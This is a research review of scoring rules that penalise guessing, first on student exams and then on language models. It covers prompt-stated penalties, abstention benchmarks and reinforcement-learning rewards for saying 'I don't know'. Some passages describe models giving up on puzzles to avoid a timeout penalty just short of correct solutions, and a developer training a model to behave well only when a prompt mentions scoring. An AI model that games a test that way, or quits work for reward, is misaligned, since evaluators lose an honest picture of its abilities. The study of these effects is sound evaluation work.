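Exam records can't fully separate students' knowledge from their willingness to guess. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, separated the two in an experiment with 406 men and women in the Boston area. They answered practice questions from an SAT history test, some with a penalty for wrong answers and some without. Without a penalty, every participant answered every question. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although Baldiga found no difference between them in knowledge or confidence. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

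Older studies disagree about how much students lose by skipping questions. A 1977 experiment by Frary and Cross found that students who went back to questions they had skipped did better than chance, and that the gain was related to personality. A larger study by Angoff and Schrader in 1984 found no reason to expect better than chance results on skipped questions, though a later reanalysis found better results in one phase. If students could only have guessed blindly on the questions they skipped, leaving them blank did not lower their scores on average.

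The gap between women and men also varies by subject. Using data from Turkey's college admissions test, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (2021) found that women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track, especially in mathematics and on hard questions, while men skipped more in literature. A general dislike of risk would not explain this reversal. The students' assessments of their own ability explained part of the difference. Ozer, Krishna and Akyol (2025), who modelled how students behave under time limits and negative marking, found no significant difference between the sexes in risk aversion. In their experiment, confidence rose when students had more time.

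Skipping more questions does not necessarily lead to lower scores. Funk and Perrone (*Gender Differences in Academic Performance*) ran a field experiment with more than 500 students in a microeconomics course in Spain. The final exam had one part that penalised wrong answers and one that did not, and the questions with penalties were chosen at random for each student. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

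### The case for and against penalties

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue for counting right answers and dropping the penalty. Under formula scoring, a student who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank, so the penalty only changes the behaviour of students who misjudge their chances or have a different goal. Scores then depend on attitude to risk and skill at judging uncertainty, as well as on knowledge. Without a penalty, every student's best strategy is to answer everything.

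When an exam has a pass mark, students may reasonably care more about passing than about their expected score. Suppose the pass mark is 50, an error loses a quarter of a point and one question remains. A student who knows she has 49.5 points should guess, even blindly, because leaving the question blank guarantees failure. A student who knows he has 50.1 should leave it blank even if he is 95% sure of the answer, because an error would fail him. An examiner therefore can't tell from these choices which student knows more.

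However, luck affects scores more when only right answers count. A student who guesses blindly on 40 five-option questions gets 8 right on average, but could easily get two or three more or fewer. If a penalty persuades such students to leave blanks, that noise disappears. In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010) simulated both effects and concluded that the best penalty is relatively high, because its bias against risk-averse students is small compared with the measurement error it prevents. The conclusion held when students had partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge and when the exam had a pass mark.

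An analysis of Turkey's university entrance exam on VoxEU, an economics website, supports the same conclusion. In simulated exams with larger penalties, including one of a full point per error, the top scorers were abler and the proportion of men among them barely changed. Some evidence also suggests that people answer more selectively when penalties are high. Research described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that students facing a high penalty gave far fewer wrong answers but only moderately fewer right ones.

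A penalty can improve the overall ranking and still lower the score of a timid student who knew enough to guess. Frary holds that any case for formula scoring has to count that harm. The simulations depend on assumptions about how students would behave under rules they have never faced, while the Chilean data record what students did. Those data make it hard to dismiss the bias as negligible everywhere.

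Examiners can also discourage guessing by rewarding blanks. In expected score, a reward of 0.2 points per blank is equivalent to the quarter-point deduction for errors, but Espinosa and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that this holds only for people who are neutral about risk. Suppose a student minds losing a point twice as much as she enjoys gaining one. Under the deduction, an error feels like losing half a point, so the confidence she needs before answering rises from 20% to 33%. If the examiner rewards blanks instead, no answer can take points away from her, and she may go back to 20%. Espinosa and Gardeazabal also show how to adjust the two rules so that they are equivalent even for people who dislike risk.

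Iriberri and Rey-Biel's *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, a study of about 10,000 mathematics tests, found that women left more questions blank than men did when each blank earned a point.

### Confidence-based marking

An examiner can let students choose their own stakes instead of imposing one penalty on everyone. Under confidence-based marking, also called certainty-based marking, students give an answer and state how sure they are. The more confident they say they are, the more marks they gain if the answer is right and lose if it is wrong. One common version has three confidence levels.

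| Level the student chooses | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | between 67% and 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

If p is the chance of being right, the expected scores are p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 2 overtakes level 1 at p = 2/3, and level 3 overtakes level 2 at p = 0.8. A student who is 50% sure should choose level 1, for an expected 0.5 points, and one who is 90% sure should choose level 3, for 2.1. Nobody has a reason to leave a blank, because an error at level 1 loses nothing, but a student who presents a guess as knowledge now risks losing points. Choosing level 3 for answers that are right only 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per question, whereas level 1 would have earned 0.6.

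The scheme resembles the proper scoring rules used in forecasting contests, but is coarser. Some decision analysis courses use proper scoring rules in full and have students assign a probability to every option, as Bickel (2010) describes in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*.

Practice with confidence-based marking doesn't necessarily teach students more of the subject. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation but not summative examination scores* reports a trial in a four-week cell biology course. It compared groups with and without such practice on the 11 final exam questions that covered the practised topics, using the other 77 questions as a benchmark. Students with the practice liked the course more but did no better in the exam. The exam used ordinary formula scoring, which could reward better judgement of one's own knowledge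 only through the choice of which questions to leave blank.

### What carries over to language models

The penalty formula is of little use outside multiple-choice tests. If a language model is asked what year a bridge opened, and 200 years are plausible, the penalty that makes a blind guess worth zero on average is 1/199, or about 0.005 points. With a penalty that small, the model should almost always answer. For open questions, the tester has to base the penalty on the harm an error causes.

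Attitude to risk is less of a problem with machines, because a model has no university place at stake and a developer can train it to maximise its expected score. It can still matter if developers care about passing a threshold or topping a leaderboard, since they may prefer a model that gambles on uncertain answers, like the student with 49.5 points.

Models, like students, can misjudge what they know. Frary notes that students who firmly believe a wrong answer lose points by following the advice to guess, when a blank would have scored better. An overconfident model loses points in the same way, and an underconfident one skips questions it could have answered, as some students do. Wording may also matter. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* examined how the framing of a scoring rule affects people's willingness to guess by asking how certain they would need to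 be before answering. A model given its scoring rule in an open rubric could be sensitive to phrasing too, so a tester should try more than one wording of the same penalty.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel's objection is weaker for AI systems. A history exam is supposed to measure knowledge of history, so skill at judging one's own knowledge distorts the score. But people who rely on an AI system's answers need it to have that skill, so a test of the system should measure it.

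## Tests that tell language models the price of an error

Unlike most students taking an exam, a language model is usually given the question without the marking scheme, so it cannot adjust to a penalty for wrong answers. Several groups of researchers have therefore stated the penalty in the prompt and recorded whether the model's abstentions change with it.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a test question an open rubric if its prompt makes clear how errors and abstentions are scored. Ordinary questions, which leave this out, are closed rubrics. They favour open rubrics because the harm of an error depends on the situation. For example, making up a weight limit for a lift is more harmful than making up the expansion of an acronym. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for an error, the tester still has to choose one, and a model that judged the stakes differently loses points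 for a reasonable decision.

For a penalty of 3 points, their rubric instructs the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. They chose this over the equivalent 3-point deduction because the reward for abstaining is the same number as the confidence threshold, so the model does not have to calculate one from the other. A small trial with the penalty wording gave similar results. For a penalty of zero, the rubric instructs the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

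Kalai and colleagues want to add these rubrics to the tests on which developers already compete, since a separate test of confident falsehoods would matter little by comparison. They examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score below a mistaken answer.

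Telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty is also useful, because models differ in how often they abstain when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. When Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark that Google built on OpenAI's SimpleQA, it tells models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had trailed the company's o4-mini on accuracy because it abstained so often, but it overtook o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess.

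### Four frontier models

The main experiment in the *Nature* study tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question without a rubric and with rubrics that set penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple consistency check to reduce errors. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It submits the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. When the rubric sets the penalty at zero and forbids abstaining, the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

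The table gives the average score per question, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. In cells with two numbers, the first is the score without the check and the second is the score with it. The last two columns give scores without the check, which Moon (2026) reproduces from the study's supplementary tables in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | Rubric, L = 0 | Rubric, L = 1 | Rubric, L = 3 | Rubric, L = 9 |
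|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Without a rubric, the check cut errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. The check raised every model's score at all four penalties when there was a rubric. The gains at L = 0 are the least informative, because at that penalty the check is in effect a second attempt at the question, with no abstaining.

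Stating the penalty in the prompt raised scores even without the check. With one point deducted per error, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a system would get by never answering. At L = 9, the average score is k(10a − 9), where k is the share of questions answered and a is the share of those answers that are right. Since k can't exceed 1, Claude Opus 4.5's score of −1.01 means that at most 80% of its answers were right, and Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50 means at most 75%. Under the rubric, they should have answered only when their chance of being right was above 90%.

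Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. But a model could also score below zero because it made a reasonable estimate of its chances and failed to compare it with the threshold. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these two faults. They are also not a ranking of the four developers, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise computing costs.

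### Abstaining more without following the price

A rubric that gives the price of an error also mentions abstaining, and the mention alone might make a model abstain more. Moon separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The three checkpoints of each model come from different stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

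In Moon's definition, a model complies with a threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above it. Compliance that pays off has three requirements:

- The model must be able to abstain as one of its possible replies.
- It must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

Moon added one line to the rubric from the *Nature* study: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The line makes abstaining an explicit option but adds no information about the penalty for an error. The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints on 500 short factual questions.

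| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 point to 9, reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points, even though errors were penalized more heavily.

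Other changes of wording had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a version that stated point penalties produced 24%. Asking for a reply of only a few words lowered the rate to 9%. Telling the checkpoints to say "I don't know" if they did not know, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model whose estimate stays the same breaks the rule if it declines a question at 50% but answers it at 90%. Without the extra line, models made sets of decisions that no fixed estimate could explain on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Moon cautions that the stated threshold might itself change a model's estimate, so some of these reversals may not be failures.

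Low confidence does not explain the flat rates in the second row of the table, because many questions were worth answering. A checkpoint should abstain on nearly everything at all three thresholds only if it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. When Moon estimated those chances from the checkpoints' own judgements, adjusted to match real success rates, 46% of the answers passed the 50% threshold, and 71% of those were correct. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, so they had plenty of room to abstain more, yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

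A model can abstain often and still choose badly which questions to answer. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, with a stated threshold of 75%, the final OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time and got all 24 of the questions it answered wrong.

### Supplying the probability

Moon tested whether the checkpoints could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate anything. The prompt contained a question, the checkpoint's earlier answer, a stated probability from 20% to 95% that this answer was correct, and the rule. The checkpoint then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

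Suppose the stated probability is 70%. The checkpoint should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. At a stated probability of 20% or 95%, it should make the same choice under both thresholds. Moon's measure is the change in behaviour where the rule requires a change, minus the change where it requires none. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

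That measure heavily penalises a model that shifts gradually, because even a response centred on the right thresholds can score about 0.2. The point at which a checkpoint becomes more likely to answer than abstain is easier to interpret. For the final OLMo 3, this point was 55% when the stated threshold was 50%, 64% when it was 75%, and 68% when it was 90%. The point rose with the threshold, as it should, but by only 13 percentage points when the threshold rose by 40.

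The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied heavily on the supplied probability, so their trouble is probably in applying the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about equally on the supplied probability and their own estimates of the answer, so their results are harder to interpret. When Moon left out the real question and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer, the average score rose to 0.182, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51.

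Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better in the version with real questions, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt will not necessarily do so when one of them is its own confidence.

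Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, which found a similar result for frontier models on multiple-choice questions. The models refused more often as the stated penalty grew, but their choices did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

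### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also leave the comparison to ordinary software. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question and then judge whether its answer was true. Moon used graded answers to convert that judgement into a realistic probability, and the software submitted the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold.

This system did answer fewer questions as the penalty for an error rose. It answered 46% of them at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, whereas the checkpoints prompted with the extra line answered between 7% and 9% at each threshold. At L = 1, the system earned about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the prompted checkpoints. At L = 3, Moon found no clear difference between their scores.

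The graded answers came from the same questions as the test, which is a favourable case. Moon also used trivia questions to set the conversion and applied it to PopQA, a collection with many obscure subjects. There, the software answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored below a system that never answers.

RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, had similar results. As Moon describes it, abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, but scores improved when the researchers later applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence. That confidence therefore contained useful information that the models' decisions didn't reflect. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, add that abstention barely changed even where high penalties made abstaining the better choice.

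### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

How much a model loses by making an error depends on the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied each score in the prompt to see which had the most effect. After every abstention, they made the model guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

If a correct answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, the break-even confidence under Chow's rule is (β + γ)/(α + β). The table shows this figure alongside the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

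| Correct / wrong / abstain | Break-even confidence | Share of answers that were wrong | Share of would-be errors withheld | Share of correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty for a wrong answer a hundred times larger barely changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour. It got 42.5% of its answers wrong, so at 100 points per error it would have lost an average of about 42 points per answer, while abstaining earned 0.4. Making the reward for abstaining a hundred times larger had much more effect, and Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward is the stronger influence. But GPT-5 mini still answered too often. Abstaining now earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1,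 so it should never have answered, but it still gave two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since the threshold in the *Nature* rubric is also a reward for abstaining, and raising it barely changed the small checkpoints' behavior. Moon suggests that whether there is a reward may matter more than how large it is. The largest reward Moon stated was also just under 1 point, far below 40.

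The full I-CALM prompt combines the first row's payoffs with a request for a confidence figure and a short list of principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. With a plain prompt, it answered 97% and got 53% of those answers wrong. Under the announced payoffs, it would score about 0.34 points per question with the full prompt and −0.05 with the plain one. The improvement is large, but the model would have scored 0.40 by never answering.

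Asking for a confidence figure unexpectedly helped GPT-5 mini. Without that request, its coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it became worse at singling out its wrong answers to withhold. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut its coverage to 29%, and the same instruction cut the much smaller Llama 3 8B's to 0.2%. As with Moon's extra line, inviting a model to abstain can make it abstain on nearly everything.

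### A test with no right option

Kim and Jung tested models on questions where abstaining is always correct. They took multiple-choice mathematics questions with ten options, removed the correct option and let the model pick one of the others or abstain. To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve, they looked at those it had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was present.

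A correct choice would have earned 4 points, and an abstention earned 0. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1% of the questions when the penalty for a wrong choice was 0.5 points, 12.8% when it was 1 point and 13.2% when it was 2 points. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt stated only the penalty, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid reduced that rate to 12.8%, and reduced Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

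The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. With 4 points for a correct choice, the three penalties put the break-even confidence at 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that has solved the problem and sees no matching option should abstain at all three, while one that wrongly believes an option matches should choose it at all three. Only a model with a confidence between 11% and 33% has reason to switch between answering and abstaining as the penalty changes, and such cases may be rare in mathematics. The test does show that models can fail to notice that every option is wrong, and that a clear instruction helps, but it reveals little about how they would respond to a much larger penalty.

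### Why the results differ

No model in these experiments fully followed the stated penalty or threshold, and wording can matter more than the number. The results conflict on whether the number matters at all. Abstention rose with the penalty in the *Nature* study and in Wu and colleagues' tests, but hardly changed in RiskEval or in Moon's checkpoints. Moon also cites two other studies that found a partial response. Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties in the prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy*, their 2025 paper on a training method called Reinforced Hesitation. Kumaran and colleagues stated thresholds in a 2026 study and found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose. Their models could also abstain too often. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

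Model size explains part of the disagreement. Moon used the same rubric as the *Nature* study and, in one comparison, a cleaned-up version of the same question set. None of the four small models tested there abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, but the frontier models generally did. In three model families, the larger version also responded more to the threshold when the prompt gave the probability.

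But size alone does not make a model abstain more as the threshold rises. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rates of two 32-billion-parameter models by less than one percentage point. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, earned 0.33 points per question at L = 3 under the original rubric, well above a system that never answers, even though its abstention rate did not rise with the threshold. A good score at one penalty therefore does not prove that a model adjusts to the penalty.

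In Kim and Jung's test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option on 19.4% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 8.6% for the far smaller Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because nearly a quarter of Qwen3-8B's replies were unusable.

Wording could account for other differences. In Moon's study, different prompts produced abstention rates from 9% to 91% at a single threshold, a wider range than any effect of the penalty. If two researchers word the same penalty differently, the abstention rates they measure may not be comparable. Testers can learn more by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the size of the penalty.

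Some replies discuss the question without committing to an answer or explicitly abstaining, so the number of abstentions depends on how replies are graded. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted these replies as abstentions, while a simple rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" did not. For one version of OLMo 3, the main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1%. In a hand-checked sample, the main grader classified 97% of replies correctly and the rule 84%. With both graders, a higher threshold did not increase abstention. Comparisons between the checkpoints' decisions and their confidence changed with the grader, and Moon treats them as fragile.

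The *Nature* study queried its models in February 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may be better at taking a stated penalty for errors into account. The original experiment cost about $2,800, so repeating it would be cheap by the field's standards.

### Users rarely state a price

One objection to stating the penalty for an error in a test is that users don't normally state one. An editor who asks what year a bridge opened does not add that a wrong year would be three times as bad as a blank. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that closed rubrics, which leave the penalty unstated, are closer to real use. They suggest that closed tests could score each question according to its context, to measure how well a model judges the severity of an error. But someone would then have to assess the harm of an error on every question. An open rubric at least gives a model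 a good score for behaviour that is desirable under the stated penalty.

An open rubric tests only whether a model can act on the stakes, while a closed one also tests whether it can work them out. The ability to act on the stakes is worth testing separately, because a model that doesn't follow an explicit threshold is unlikely to follow one it has to infer.

Success on open rubrics would not show that a model behaves well without them. A developer could train a model to abstain carefully when a prompt mentions scoring and to guess otherwise. Moon's checkpoints already behave differently in the two situations, abstaining 4% of the time when the prompt contains neither a rule nor the extra line. A leaderboard could guard against this by publishing results for the same questions with and without the rubric.

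Open rubrics also force a model to either answer or abstain, whereas in a real conversation it can hedge. The editor might be happiest with "probably 1932, but check it". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and would like future tests to give credit for such hedged replies.

The objection is weaker when a company builds a product on a model, because the company can state how bad an error is once in its standing instructions, whatever its users type. The newspaper could tell its assistant that a wrong fact is three times as bad as a missing one. Because the wording changed abstention so much in these experiments, the newspaper should test the exact instruction on questions with known answers before relying on it. If it has enough of those answers, it could also ask the assistant for its confidence and use software to apply the threshold.

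## Training experiments that reward saying "I don't know"

Stating a penalty in the prompt often has little effect on when a model abstains. A developer can instead apply the penalty during training, when rewards change the model itself.

### How a price enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to the same question, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two replies, an abstention and a false answer. If both get −1, training favours neither. If a correct answer receives 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the abstention is above the group's average and becomes more likely.

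Suppose a model replies to a question four times, with one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0, the average reward is (1 − 2L)/4. At L = 0.25 the average is 0.125, so training discourages the abstention because it earns less than average. At L = 1 the average is −0.25, so training encourages it. The effect reverses at L = 0.5, where the confidence threshold is one third, the same as the share of the three answers that are right. Training therefore pushes the model towards the break-even rule.

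Raising the penalty for errors can teach a model to abstain only if it sometimes abstains during training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, which again makes t the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Training subtracts the average reward of each group of replies. If every reply in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards equally, so the subtraction cancels the change.

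### Rewards that are too low or too high

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, while the reward for abstaining varied. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the percentages of questions that each model got right, got wrong and declined.

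| Abstention reward | Equivalent penalty L | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the lowest reward for abstaining, guessing always had the higher expected score, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering altogether and scored 0.30 points per question. The version trained at a reward of 0 would have scored slightly more under the same rules, about 0.32, because it still answered some questions and got most of them right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this difference could be chance.

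In *Knowing When to Quit*, the abstention reward represents the value of the fallback, but it also controls how often the model abstains. These two uses can conflict when developers choose a reward because it produces a reasonable-looking abstention rate. A developer who lowers the reward to keep a model like Granite answering is no longer training it to account for the harm that errors do to users.

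On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong for the version without the extra step. The random examples had taught the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to do so. The extra step lost 31 correct answers per hundred problems and prevented only eight errors, which is worthwhile only if L is above about 4. The reward had set L at a third.

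### Collapse into constant abstention

A model can fall silent even on questions it would answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that this can happen under three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so losses on hard ones also make it less likely to answer easy ones.
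- Abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 4.5 points, and abstaining earns 0. A model is right on 90% of the easy half of its questions and 20% of the hard half. It earns an average of 0.45 points when it answers an easy question and loses 3.4 when it answers a hard one, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. If training makes the model less likely to answer easy and hard questions alike, the developer sees the average reward rise towards zero, although answering only the easy questions would earn an average of 0.225 points.

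Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull this model back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that the pull fades when the model rarely answers, which is when it is most needed. If a is the probability of answering, both the effect of the reward and the pull are proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts.

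They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using factual questions chosen so that answering all of them lost points. On 500 separate questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000, so losses on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

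In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering just as quickly, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Both models had to use the first word of the reply to choose whether to answer or refuse. A model that can reason first and refuse in its own words may behave differently.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, can also change the effective penalty for a wrong answer. It divides each reply's distance from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong. With a penalty of L = 1, the wrong reply is 0.875 points below average and the standard deviation is 0.33. At L = 9, both numbers are nine times as large, so the ratio is still about 2.6. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. GRPO then encourages answers that are more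 than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90%. Leaving out the division, as Terven and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. Granite got 47% of the medical questions right before training, and its abstentions rose sharply when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, above the highest threshold it faced, 65%. *TruthRL* reported fewer false answers without runaway abstention. In groups of replies with both an abstention and a correct answer, abstention became less common as training went on. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because *TruthRL* used L = 1, where GRPO's distortion makes no difference, and its training questions may not have met the first condition.

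### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, at penalties from 0 to 10. The model trained with no penalty got 88.5% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. The one trained with a penalty of 10 got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

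They then scored each model at every penalty, which shows how a model performs when the penalty in use differs from the one in training. The table gives the average score per problem.

| Trained at | Used at L = 0 | Used at L = 1 | Used at L = 2 | Used at L = 5 | Used at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| L = 1 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.558 | 0.233 |
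| L = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
| L = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| L = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.392 |

Training with too low a penalty for errors did more damage than training with too high a one. When errors lose 10 points, the model trained without a penalty scores 0.59 points per problem below the best model. When errors are free, the model trained with a 10-point penalty (L = 10) falls short by only 0.25. Between these extremes, the exact training penalty hardly mattered. The model trained at L = 2 was within 0.03 points of the best at every penalty up to 5. A developer who is unsure which penalty to use could reasonably choose a moderate one, unless errors might be extremely harmful.

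The same method sometimes trained a model to abstain on everything. On logic puzzles, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B got 84% right when trained without a penalty. With a penalty of L = 10, which sets the threshold at 91%, its abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%. At L = 20, it abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. At penalties of 5 or less, where the threshold is below 84%, neither the temporary jump nor the permanent collapse occurred.

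Constant abstention isn't always a failure, though. On medical questions at L = 10, a model abstained 99.6% of the time. That was close to the best policy available, because none of the medical models, whatever their penalty, was right on as many as 91% of the questions it answered.

The puzzle experiment also penalized timeouts. The penalty for a reply that ran past 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer, while abstaining had no penalty. Before training, about 90% of replies to hard puzzles hit the limit. The trained models wrote shorter replies and learned to give up before reaching it. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions, and in 59% of them the stated reason was time or effort. In some of these, the model gave up just short of a correct solution.

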